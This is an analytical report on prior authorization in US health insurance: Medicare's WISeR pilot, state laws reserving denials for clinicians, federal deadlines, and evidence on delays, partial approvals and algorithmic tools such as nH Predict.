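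Testing whether one-sided review caused the delays would require comparing requests handled under different review rules. All six companies work under the same rule, and none reviewed these requests for traditional Medicare before 2026. Medicare's regional contractors already handle prior authorization for some other services without earning a fee for denials, so comparing their late answers and dismissals with WISeR's would help isolate the effect of the fee. Comparing the pilot's two routes could help isolate the effect of the review rule, since clinicians check approvals on only one of them. But doctors choose their route, and those willing to treat before knowing whether Medicare will pay may have stronger cases.

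### Congress and the pilot's future

In December 2025, four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department argued that its notice was only guidance. In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice was a rule because it placed new requirements on doctors and could affect decisions about their claims. The ruling did not address whether the companies' decisions were correct.

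Democrats in Congress also wrote to CMS in June to ask for more data on the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. Opposition also came from the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee, which in June had approved a spending bill that would bar CMS from using federal money to run the pilot or anything similar in traditional Medicare.

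CMS has considered extending the pilot to services that are more urgent. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. In June 2026, a senior CMS official told KFF Health News that the agency was not considering any changes to the list of services.

The House spending bill stalled. Congress passed a temporary spending law instead, which according to Hanson left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives the pilot's opponents a chance to add a ban to the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the programme.

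## Which insurance decisions the law says a person must make

In the WISeR pilot, Medicare itself required a clinician to confirm denials. For private insurers, similar rules come from state statutes and federal regulations, which differ in the decisions they cover. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an overview from a company that runs conferences for health insurers, counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, and more than a dozen with such laws in total. These laws share the principle that an algorithm may not make the final decision on a denial. Whether a person must also decide on a delay, a shorter stay or a lower payment depends on the few verbs each law uses to name the decisions it covers.

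Many of these laws contain both a clinician clause, which reserves certain decisions for doctors or other health professionals, and a software clause, which limits what a program may do. The software clause often lists more kinds of decision but can be much easier to satisfy.

### Deny, delay, modify, downgrade

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, but this requirement covers only denials. The law also bars insurers from using AI as the "sole means" to deny, delay or modify care. If a program recommends putting a request on hold and a clerk agrees, AI is arguably not the sole means, and the law does not require a clinician. The bill's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, also spoke of "denying care" when explaining why doctors should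 decide, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026).

Washington's definition of AI narrows the software clause further. The definition covers machine learning and related methods that train statistical models on data. A fixed rule that sends back every request missing a certain form involves no training, so the restriction on delays probably doesn't apply to it.

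California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) is stricter. Only a licensed clinician may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity, and software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground, even if a clerk agrees. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool," which would include a fixed rule. An insurer that delays a request must explain why in writing and give the doctor the name and direct telephone number of the health professional responsible. However, the ban on delays by software applies only when the delay is based at least partly on medical necessity, so an insurer could argue that it does not cover a hold for missing paperwork.

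The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* covers downgrades as well as denials. For requests made from January 2027, a physician in the same or a similar specialty must make any decision to deny or downgrade another physician's request, and must sign a statement of the reasons. An insurer downgrades a request if it substitutes a lower-level service or reclassifies an urgent request as a standard one. Reclassification can cause a long delay, because under the Iowa Legislature's *House File 303* insurers have 48 hours to answer urgent requests but ten days for others, or fifteen if the case is complex or requests are unusually numerous. For other kinds of delay, Iowa doesn't require a physician's decision and only prohibits using AI as the sole basis.

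The federal rule for Medicare Advantage also covers more than denials, although KFF and others usually summarize it as a rule about denials. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a clinician with suitable expertise to review any medical-necessity decision that the plan expects to be "partially or fully adverse", so partial approvals need the same review as denials. A delay that would harm the patient's health counts as a decision the patient can appeal, but a clinician has to review only decisions that the plan is about to issue. The rule therefore doesn't require a clinician to review a request that the plan leaves undecided.

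### Thirty days cut to sixteen

Suppose a doctor requests thirty days in a nursing facility and the insurer approves sixteen. In California this is a modification, and in Medicare Advantage it is a partially adverse decision, so a clinician must make the decision in both cases. It is less clear whether Iowa requires a clinician, because sixteen days in the same facility are arguably the same service for a shorter time, rather than a lower-level service such as physiotherapy at home.

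Washington's law is also ambiguous about whether its clinician clause covers partial approvals. The law lets patients appeal if the insurer approves a "less intensive" service than the doctor requested, but the clinician clause uses only the word "deny". Because the software clause uses "deny, delay, or modify", an insurer could argue that legislators deliberately left modifications out of the clinician clause. The patient could reply that approving sixteen of thirty requested days means denying the other fourteen.

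All four laws require a clinician for a denial on medical grounds. The table shows whether they also require one for other outcomes.

| Law | Partial approval | Delay or request for documents | Dismissal over paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | Unclear | No, but AI may not be the sole means of delay | No |
| California SB 1120 | Yes | Not expressly, but software may not delay care on medical grounds | No |
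| Iowa HF 2635 | Yes, if the insurer substitutes a lower-level service | Only if the insurer reclassifies an urgent request as standard | Unclear |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | No, but the patient can appeal a harmful delay | No |

Dismissals mostly do not require clinician review because these clauses apply to decisions about medical necessity, and an insurer that closes an incomplete request has not made one. The same gap exists for other administrative decisions. KFF notes that state laws do not necessarily cover a finding that the patient's plan excludes a treatment. Iowa's clinician clause is broader, applying to any denial or downgrade without mentioning medical necessity, but the law does not specify whether a dismissal is a denial. In Medicare Advantage, a dismissal is binding unless the plan reverses it on reconsideration or vacates it, according to FindLaw.

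Some insurers have already tried to use definitions to avoid oversight. CPR (2025), a coalition that campaigns for access to rehabilitation, describes a dispute over "organization determinations", the coverage decisions that carry a right to notice and appeal in Medicare Advantage. According to CMS, some plans claimed that decisions made while a patient was already receiving care were not organization determinations. Some also argued that a hospital gave up its right to appeal by admitting the patient without waiting for an answer. Because the clinician requirement applies to organization determinations, the plans' reading would also have exempted decisions made during care from that requirement.

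CMS rejected this reading in April 2025. Under the new rule, plans' decisions can be appealed whether they come before, during or after treatment (Animashaun, 2025, *CMS Finalizes CY 2026 Medicare Advantage and Medicare Part D Rule*). In this dispute, plans relabelled a decision so that fewer rules would apply to it, which is simpler than substituting a different decision. They may not have wanted to avoid clinicians in particular, since avoiding appeals would have been reason enough.

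### Lower payments after treatment

An insurer can also approve a treatment and then pay less for it than the doctor billed. Doctors bill with codes that reflect how demanding a visit was, and an insurer can change a code to a cheaper one, which is called "downcoding." The patient has already had the treatment, so a law on denials before treatment does not apply. The American Medical Association, which represents the doctors who lose the money, complains in its *State Advocacy Update* (2026) that automated programs reduce payments without anyone reviewing the patient's record.

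The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, which takes effect in January 2028, lets software identify claims for downcoding but requires a "natural person" to make or review each decision. That person need not be a clinician and must consider the information on the claim, which is much less than the full medical record. Someone with experience of providing the service must examine the records only if the doctor disputes the decision. The initial review could therefore be quick and superficial without breaking the law. Indiana's law, as RISE describes it, requires review by a health care professional before an insurer downcodes a claim on the basis of AI alone.

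According to the Illinois act's findings, improper downcoding may also discourage doctors from treating people with complex conditions. If so, a law that covers only denials would miss this loss of care, because there would be no request for an insurer to deny. The act is not yet in force, so there is no evidence on whether human review reduces downcoding.

### The case for automatic approvals

None of these laws clearly requires a clinician to confirm an approval. Washington expressly allows algorithms to approve requests. Georgia's law takes effect in January 2027 and, according to the National Law Review, authorizes AI to automate tasks and participate in decisions but requires a qualified person for adverse determinations. California's law is unclear on this point. One provision allows only a clinician to make a "determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval, but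 another refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" without requiring a licence.

The best argument for this one-sided arrangement is that clinicians' time is scarce and most requests end in approval. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and its clinicians can read 200. If software immediately approves 850 straightforward requests, the clinicians can read the other 150. If they had to read all 1,000, the backlog would grow by 800 a day. After five working days, 4,000 patients would be waiting, most of them for requests that would eventually be approved. The clinicians would need twenty days to clear that backlog even if no new requests arrived. The insurer could hire more clinicians, but some of them would otherwise be treating patients.

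Checking approvals would also do less for the patient than checking denials. An approval follows the recommendation of a doctor who has examined the patient, while a denial overrules it, often when no one at the insurer has met the patient. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* criticizes automated denials but accepts that automated approvals can reduce delays. It cites a survey in which roughly three-quarters of health plans said they used AI for approvals, while about 8 to 12 percent used it to support denials.

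Wrong approvals can still do harm. A patient may undergo an unnecessary operation, and other customers pay for it through their premiums. An insurer can look for patterns of wrong approvals across many claims without delaying every request, but it must not correct its mistakes at the patient's expense. Under the April 2025 rule, a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a hospital admission may reverse its decision only for fraud or obvious error. Without such a limit, an insurer could approve requests automatically and withdraw the approvals later.

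This argument supports unreviewed approvals only if they are prompt and complete. Approving sixteen of thirty requested days takes the same medical judgement as refusing the other fourteen. Delaying a request doesn't save clinicians any work, because somebody still has to decide it. A deadline limits delay without using clinicians' time, whereas requiring a clinician to sign every query about a missing document would use up the time that automatic approvals free. Signing those queries would also do nothing to check the insurer's choice of which requests to approve immediately, and that choice, like EviCore's adjustable threshold, determines who has to wait.

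### When the clock starts

A rule that CMS published in the Federal Register (2024) sets the main federal deadlines. Since January 2026, health plans have generally had 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven calendar days to answer a standard one. The rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, but excludes drugs. Insurers on the federal marketplaces, where people buy their own coverage, still have fifteen days for standard requests.

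Washington's limit for standard requests is shorter than the federal one and California's is about as long, but both states start counting later. A Washington insurer has three days, excluding holidays, to answer a standard electronic request after it is submitted with all the necessary information. A California insurer has five business days from when it receives the information it reasonably needs and has asked for. The federal limit runs from when the plan receives the request, even if documents are missing.

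Suppose a doctor submits an incomplete request, the insurer asks for a scan report the next day, and the report arrives on day 11. An insurer in Washington then has until day 14 to answer, and one in California has until about day 18. A Medicare Advantage plan has to answer by day 7, before the report arrives, unless it has grounds for an extension. The federal deadline comes first in this example because a plan cannot pause it just by asking for another document.

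Both states restrict insurers' requests for more information. Washington gives insurers one day to ask for anything missing from an electronic request. California allows them to ask only for information they reasonably need. If they cannot decide on time, they must tell the patient what is missing and when to expect an answer. The regulator can impose a penalty for each missed deadline. These safeguards work best when someone checks whether the insurer needed the document it asked for.

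A Medicare Advantage plan can take up to fourteen more days, for a total of twenty-one, if the patient asks for more time, if the plan needs evidence from a doctor outside its network that could change a decision to deny, or if extraordinary or otherwise non-routine circumstances make an extension in the patient's interest. Routine delays in getting records from the plan's own network doctors do not qualify. Medicaid managed care plans have more freedom, because they can extend the deadline if they justify the need for more information and show how waiting benefits the patient.

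Under the federal rule, a Medicare Advantage plan that refuses to treat a request as urgent must move it to the standard track, which raises the time limit from three days to seven. Iowa's new law would treat a similar change as a downgrade, which only a doctor could make, but the law does not apply to Medicare Advantage.

Deadlines may also shift plans in the other direction, from delay to denial. If a document is still missing on day 7, a plan can meet the deadline by refusing the request. Several commenters on the proposed rule warned CMS that shorter deadlines could increase denials. CMS replied that electronic systems due in 2027 would show doctors which documents to send, and that plans would have to give a specific reason for every denial. The warning was a prediction based on the plans' incentives. An insurer also has more reason to use partial approvals wherever the clinician clause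 doesn't cover them, because its denials are reviewed and a deadline limits its delays.

A missed deadline does not approve the request, and in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care it generally counts as an adverse decision that the patient can appeal. A patient may therefore have to appeal even though no clinician ever considered the request. The rule also requires plans to publish their approval and denial rates and their average and median decision times. It does not require separate figures for partial approvals or dismissals, so an insurer could issue more of either without the change being obvious in its published figures.

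### Patients outside the state laws

Many employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. According to KFF, these self-insured plans cover most workers who have insurance through an employer. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts them from state insurance law and would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. Illinois's downcoding act explicitly excludes them.

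ERISA, a federal law, entitles workers in self-insured plans to a "full and fair" review of their claims, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what that means for AI. The department sued a large plan administrator for allegedly denying claims automatically and in bulk without considering each one, and the settlement created a fund for the affected patients. Many insurers also promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials of prior authorization, but that pledge is voluntary and, as KFF describes it, covers only denials.

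Federal law also overrides state law for Medicare Advantage, except on licensing and solvency. Washington's act does not yet cover Medicaid managed care, although the legislature said it intended to add those plans "as soon as feasible". The same insurer may handle similar requests from two neighbours under different rules because one works for a self-insured employer. This is confusing for patients, but it lets researchers compare patients covered by a state law with those who are not. If California's law causes insurers to replace partial approvals with paperwork delays, the change should be larger among the patients it covers than among those in self-insured plans run by the same insurer.

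The Trump administration wants to override more state law. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program argues that an executive order cannot by itself cancel state laws, though the threat of lawsuits may discourage states from enforcing them. The administration later asked Congress to pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protections. In May 2026, KFF still described the fate of state rules on insurance decisions as an open question.

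If Congress pre-empted state AI laws, the software clauses would be at greater risk than the clinician clauses. California's requirement that a clinician make every medical denial or modification does not mention software and applies even to an insurer that works entirely on paper, so it might survive, depending on how Congress worded the law. The ban on software delaying care would be harder to defend, and the clinician clause does not cover delay.

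## Delays and partial approvals in private Medicare plans: the evidence

In March 2026, the federal rule that sets insurers' deadlines for answering prior-authorization requests required them for the first time to publish how long they take. The new figures and older counts of denials measure denials fairly well, delays poorly and partial approvals hardly at all. Much of the evidence on how often private Medicare plans withhold care through delays and partial approvals therefore comes from surveys and government investigations.

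### The first published figures

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiled 2025 figures from 14 large insurers, which cover about 71 million people in three markets. KFF weighted the averages by enrolment.

| Market | Standard requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Median time to answer a standard request |
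|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% | 1 day |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% | 1 day |
| Federal marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% | 0.9 days |

Medicare Advantage plans had fourteen days to answer a standard request in 2025, and the median answer took one day. The appeal results are more worrying, since plans reversed two-thirds of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. Some of those reversals may have happened because the doctor added a document missing from the first request, not because the plan had made a mistake.

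Among the six Medicare Advantage insurers in the analysis, denial rates for standard requests ranged from 5 percent at Elevance to 17 percent at UnitedHealth. But an insurer's denial rate depends heavily on how many routine requests it requires. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per enrollee in 2024 and wholly or partly denied 12.8 percent of them, while Elevance received 3.0 per enrollee and denied 4.2 percent. That is about 128 denials per 1,000 enrollees at UnitedHealth and 126 at Elevance.

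An insurer could lower its denial rate by requiring approval for services it always approves, which would make work for doctors and help no patient. Dropping such requirements would raise the rate. Healthcare Dive reports that major insurers say they have eliminated 11 percent of prior authorizations. If they would have approved all of those requests anyway, a denial rate of 12 percent would rise to about 13.5 percent without anyone losing care.

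Denial rates also depend on how they are averaged. In April, KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* (2026) noted that UnitedHealthcare's website gave an approval rate of 95 percent in Medicare Advantage, which implies a denial rate of 5 percent, not 17. Neither article explains the difference, but weighting alone could produce one that large. Suppose an insurer has two contracts with equal enrolment. It denies 2 percent of 900 requests under one and 32 percent of 100 requests under the other. Overall, it denies 50 of 1,000 requests, or 5 percent, but the average weighted by enrolment is 17 percent. Readers often cannot check for this, because insurers don't have to publish the number of requests they receive.

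### Where partial approvals go

CMS's *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting*, an optional template for insurers, has one row for approved requests and one for denied. In its sample data the two rows add up to the total, which leaves no place to report a partial approval, such as ten of fourteen requested therapy sessions.

Wisconsin's Medicaid programme added a third row to its figures for partial denials. Of 165,012 standard requests in 2025, it approved 148,796, denied 6,556 and partly denied 9,660, according to the Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting Year 2025*. Partial denials outnumbered full denials by 47 percent. If the programme had reported only approvals and denials, its denial rate could have been 4.0 percent with partial denials counted as approvals, or 9.8 percent with them counted as denials.

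Wisconsin's figures come from a public programme, and private Medicare plans may grant partial approvals more or less often. An older dataset counts partial approvals separately for Medicare Advantage, because insurers must tell CMS whether each decision was fully favourable, partially favourable or adverse. KFF reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests in 2023 and 4.1 million in 2024. Full denials made up 81 percent of these in 2023 and 73 percent in 2024. The numbers in the table are calculated from these figures.

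| Medicare Advantage | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 49.8 million | 52.8 million |
| Denied in full | About 2.6 million (5.2%) | About 3.0 million (5.6%) |
| Approved in part | About 0.6 million (1.2%) | About 1.1 million (2.1%) |

Partial approvals rose by roughly 80 percent in the year that stricter federal rules on denials took effect. From January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans could use prior authorization only to confirm a diagnosis or medical need, and had to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those existed. The rise would be consistent with plans substituting partial approvals for denials.

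Full denials rose too, though they should have fallen if plans were replacing them with partial approvals. Medicare Advantage requires a clinician to review partially adverse decisions as well, so a plan could not avoid that review by granting part of a request. Some plans may have partly approved requests they would previously have refused altogether, which would be better for patients. The two years may also cover slightly different plans. According to its notes, KFF excluded Anthem's Blue Cross contracts for 2023 after they failed data checks.

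Even this better count treats all partial approvals alike. Approving thirteen of fourteen requested sessions adds one to the total, and so does approving only one of the fourteen. To measure the care withheld, CMS would need to know how much the doctor requested and how much the plan approved.

### When the clock stops

Insurers measure response time from receiving a request to deciding it. Suppose a doctor requests a scan on Monday and the insurer denies it on Tuesday because a report is missing. The following Monday, the doctor sends a new request with the report, and the insurer approves it on Tuesday. The insurer has answered each request in one day, but the patient has waited eight days.

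Insurers may also respond by asking for more information, according to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, but the template has no row for that response. If the request stays open, the wait at least raises the average response time. If the doctor withdraws the request or the insurer dismisses it, KFF's counts of Medicare Advantage decisions exclude it.

The median can also be short when some answers take much longer. The state Medicaid agency Hawaii Med-QUEST (2026) reported a median of one day for standard requests in 2025 but a mean of 4.2 days. If the faster half of the answers took no more than a day each, the slower half must have averaged at least 7.4 days. In Wisconsin, the median was also one day and the mean was 3.1 days, so the same calculation gives an average of at least 5.2 days for the slower half. Insurers have to publish both the mean and the median, but KFF's analysis compares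 only medians.

Insurers don't have to publish the most useful measures of delay, which are the share of requests they approved on time and the share they denied after extending the deadline. They must publish the share they approved after an extension, but they reported it so inconsistently that KFF left the figure out.

Two Medicaid reports from the West Virginia Bureau for Medical Services show far more approvals after a deadline extension than denials. The *CMS Prior Authorization Metrics Report* records 33,037 standard requests and only eight denials, but 3,196 of the approvals, nearly one in ten, came only after reviewers had extended the deadline. In the other report, the denial rate was 1.5 percent, and 27.5 percent of requests were approved only after an extension. Most of the extended approvals in both reports still counted as timely.

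A programme can therefore deny almost no requests and still make many patients wait. The reports do not give the reasons for the extensions, and in some cases the doctor may have needed more time. The second report also lists 1,388 timely denials out of 694 total denials, which is an obvious error.

Repeated requests affect approval rates as well as waiting times. Select Health, a Medicare Advantage insurer, counts initial requests together with "concurrent" reviews, those done during care, in its *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*. Suppose a doctor wants thirty days in a nursing facility for a patient. The plan approves seven days, then five, then four, and refuses the remaining fourteen. The patient gets sixteen of the thirty days, but the plan can report that it approved three of four requests.

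In April, CMS (2026) proposed to fill some of these gaps by requiring insurers to report how many urgent requests they denied after an extension. According to KFF, the proposal would require counts as well as percentages, but not separate figures for each type of service.

### Harm from waiting

Doctors widely report that delays harm patients. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a 2023 American Medical Association survey. In that survey, 78 percent of physicians said that prior authorization sometimes led patients to abandon treatment, and 24 percent said that it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* describes similar results from a 2024 survey cited by law professor Jennifer Oliva, in which 82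 percent said that delays can lead patients to abandon treatment, and 88 percent said that delays increase the use of other care, such as emergency visits.

These percentages count doctors, not patients. Suppose that 100 doctors each submit 500 requests a year and 24 of them remember a serious adverse event. If each of the 24 remembers one, then 24 of 50,000 requests involved such an event, or about 0.05 percent. If each remembers ten, the share is about 0.5 percent. The survey result would be 24 percent in both cases. Doctors also dislike the paperwork and may remember the worst cases best, and they cannot know how the patient would have done without the delay.

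Patients' own accounts are also difficult to square with a median of one day. In a KFF poll from July 2025, 24 percent of insured adults said that their insurer had delayed a service, treatment or medication in the past two years. Both figures can be right. Medicare Advantage enrollees average about 1.7 requests a year, or 3.4 over two years. If 8 percent of requests led to a long wait, and the risk was the same each time, someone with an average number of requests would have about a 25 percent chance of at least one long wait. The median would still be a day. (The poll covered adults with all kinds of insurance, so this only shows that the two figures are compatible.)

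Comparing patients who waited with patients who didn't would provide stronger evidence, but only if the two groups were otherwise similar. Plans answer urgent requests faster, so the patients with the shortest waits may be the sickest, and a simple comparison could make delay look harmless or even beneficial.

*Refusal of Recovery* mentions research with a comparison group, but it concerns how much care patients received, not how long they waited. Medicare Advantage enrollees use less post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, than people in traditional Medicare. Some studies, including one of hip-fracture patients published in 2018, found that these enrollees did as well or better, for instance returning to hospital less often. Most such studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before some of the largest increases in denials, and private plans may have had healthier members. Still,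 the findings are a reason not to assume that every withheld day of care does harm.

Insurers may give no weight to the time patients spend waiting. In 2019, CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model that could automatically approve hospital and nursing-facility admissions. CVS tried two settings on Medicare Advantage requests. "Maximize savings" produced a net gain of about $3.6 million, while "Maximize auto-approvals" produced a net loss of more than $400,000. The second setting approved more requests that CVS staff thought the company should have denied, 2.1 percent compared with 1.5 percent. Over nearly half a million requests, these approvals cost at least $8 million more than under the first setting.

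According to the subcommittee, the calculation compared savings in staff time with the cost of mistaken approvals, but did not include the time patients spend waiting for a human reviewer. CVS began using the model in May 2023, only for skilled nursing facilities, and told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

### Nursing-home stays that end early

A plan can approve a nursing-home stay for a short period and decide later whether to pay for more. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, says in *Senate Report on MA Plans Reveals Troubling Data* that its members repeatedly report short durations of care even when plans approve it. One nursing-home operator told McKnight's Long-Term Care News that Medicare Advantage stays usually last between seven and twenty days, and that patients often get only about ten days of therapy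 because many arrive too frail to start at once. Nursing homes lose income when stays end early, and neither source gives the number of patients affected.

The best-known dispute over such decisions concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. Its owner, naviHealth, manages post-acute care for several insurers and has been part of UnitedHealth Group since 2020. The algorithm is also at issue in the class action in which Carol Clemens is a plaintiff.

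The Senate subcommittee obtained a naviHealth document about a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The document projected that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused to cover any more care on day 17.

The match is striking, but one case cannot show that the estimate determined the date. A reviewer who had never seen the estimate might also have ended coverage then. If reviewers follow the algorithm, end dates across thousands of stays should cluster just after the projected dates, and they should cluster less in plans that don't use the algorithm. Testing this would require projected and actual dates for all patients, including those whose stays ran longer than predicted.

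UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict does not decide whether to admit patients to a facility. All three insurers that the subcommittee investigated, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, said their automated systems could only approve requests and people made the final denials. Software can still affect their decisions. CVS reviewers could see what its systems had recommended, although CVS said it did not direct them to look. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests for automatic approval or human review, the denial rate rose. The company attributed this to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed.

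### More denials under human review

The subcommittee's main evidence concerns admissions to post-acute care, for which UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose steeply while its overall rate barely moved.

| UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage denial rates | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 83.7% |
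| All three types of facility | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |

The number of post-acute denials by UnitedHealthcare more than tripled, from about 22,000 to about 74,000. The increase did not show in the overall denial rate because post-acute care makes up a small share of all requests. CMS saw only the overall rate, since it did not collect figures for each type of care. Insurers could therefore deny more of the most expensive care without attracting attention, although the subcommittee did not establish that UnitedHealthcare raised its denials for that reason.

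Clinicians' involvement did not prevent the rise, and Humana's records suggest that its training of reviewers was one reason. Late in 2021, Humana held two training sessions on long-term acute care hospitals, each for more than 120 reviewers, up from seven at each session the year before. One presentation described these hospitals as a "high cost intervention", and in both sessions the right answer to the sample case was to deny admission. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 49.5 percent in 2021 to 61.4 percent in 2022. Part of this increase was a return to normal, since Humana had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic and its rate in 2019 was 57.3 percent.

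Denying a nursing-facility stay often means sending the patient home with visits from a nurse or therapist. At traditional Medicare's prices in 2022, thirty days of home health care averaged about $1,907, and a nursing-facility stay about $14,650. UnitedHealthcare's home health requests more than quadrupled in the first full year that naviHealth ran its post-acute care, and the denial rate for those requests fell over the period studied.

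This looks like a shift from expensive care to cheaper care. UnitedHealthcare gave other explanations. It said that it had begun requiring authorization for more home health services, which would increase requests even if no patient changed treatment, and that patients had come to prefer care at home. The subcommittee could not tell how many home health requests came from people who had been refused a nursing facility.

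### How many denials were wrong

In 2022, the inspector general of the federal health department reported on a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage plans had denied in 2019. According to the Senate subcommittee, 13 percent of the denied prior-authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases, plans said the patient could manage with less intensive care, but that care was not clinically sufficient.

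A newer HHS OIG report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), examines requests for nursing-facility admission at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18 percent of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those they reconsidered. The contractor NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors.

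Out of 1,000 requests, then, insurers denied 120. About 22 of those denials led to an appeal and about 21 to a reversal, leaving roughly 98 that no one appealed. The 95 percent reversal rate can't be applied to these 98, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, but some of them may still have been wrong. Checking a sample of denials whether or not anyone had appealed, as the inspector general did earlier, would give a better estimate of how many were.

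Such a low appeal rate gives insurers little financial reason to avoid wrongful denials. Suppose a plan wrongly denies a nursing-facility stay and pays for home care instead, saving 12,743 dollars at the prices above. If 18 percent of patients appeal and 95 percent of them succeed, the plan keeps an average of about 10,600 dollars per wrongful denial. Patients with strong cases probably appeal more often than that, and private plans negotiate their own prices, so the true average may well be lower.

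Denial rates are much higher for more intensive care. According to Fierce Healthcare's report on the inspector general's companion study, UnitedHealthcare denied 66 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, Humana 54 percent and Aetna 51 percent, against an average of 41 percent at the other insurers. The American Hospital Association notes that reversal rates for these denials ranged from 14 to 86 percent. That range could mean that some plans make far more mistakes than others, or that some are much more willing to reverse their denials.

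Both of the inspector general's 2026 studies examine whether plans approve patients' admission to a facility. A plan that pays for ten days and then stops still counts as having approved the admission, so these studies cannot show how often plans end coverage early.

### Approving a stay and paying less for it

An insurer can also approve a hospital stay but pay a lower rate because it judges that the patient's illness was not severe enough for the full rate. Aetna announced such a policy in 2025, and hospitals objected. If the insurer would otherwise have refused the inpatient stay and paid for a cheaper category of care, the policy can save it the same amount without a denial. The immediate loss falls on the hospital, since the patient has already had the care.

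This makes severity-based payment a close substitute for denial, at least for the insurer. It is also fairly easy to overlook, because the published prior-authorization figures show whether the insurer approved the care, not what it paid. A shift from denials to lower payments would raise the approval rate, which a reader could easily take as good news for hospitals.

The same figures do not capture approvals that an insurer later withdraws. The nursing-home operator who spoke to McKnight's described preliminary approvals followed by retroactive denials, then months of submitting records and appealing to get paid.

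### A reviewer that plans can anticipate

Medicare Advantage offers a rough test of how insurers respond to one-sided review. When a patient appeals and the plan upholds its denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, but no one checks the decision if the plan reverses the denial. Medicaid managed care and the federal marketplace have no automatic review of this kind.

Medicare Advantage plans reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 and 43 percent in the other two markets. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of independent review may lead plans to examine their denials more closely on appeal. Humana described this incentive in a training presentation: "Our star rating is affected by the rate we are overturned by Maximus." Maximus conducts the independent reviews, and star ratings help people choose between plans.

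If this explanation is right, insurers shift away from the class of decisions that someone inspects, which in this case helps patients. The evidence is only suggestive, since the three markets serve different people and cover different mixes of treatment. The gap persists within at least one company, Centene, which reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54 percent in the marketplace, but those two groups of patients also differ.

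Appeals benefit only the people who make them, and in 2024, 11.5 percent of denied requests in Medicare Advantage were appealed. An insurer that could predict who would appeal could take more care over those patients and less over the rest. In emails from December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. The stated aim was to make the correct decision at the start. The Senate subcommittee suspected that the company was concerned with the denials most likely to cause it trouble, rather than with wrongful denials in general. The emails don't show that the company had a working system. CVS planned a model to predict the volume of appeals in 2020 but never used it.

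### Whether checking denials caused the rest

These figures and investigations don't show whether insurers responded to clinician review of denials by delaying more requests or approving more of them only in part. The trends fit poorly with the idea that insurers substituted delays and partial approvals for denials. UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials rose between 2019 and 2022 even though people had to make the final decision, and full denials across Medicare Advantage rose again in 2024. Trends in delay can't be examined yet because the published response times begin with 2025.

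The next set of figures will allow a better comparison because, in January 2026, the deadline for standard requests fell by half in Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care but stayed the same in the federal marketplace. UnitedHealth operates in all three markets. If the shorter deadline pushes insurers from delay into denial, denial rates should rise more in the first two markets than in the third, and more at insurers that used to answer slowly. If insurers use extensions to get around the deadline, extensions should become more common. This comparison would test the effect of a rule that limits delay, rather than one that covers only denials.

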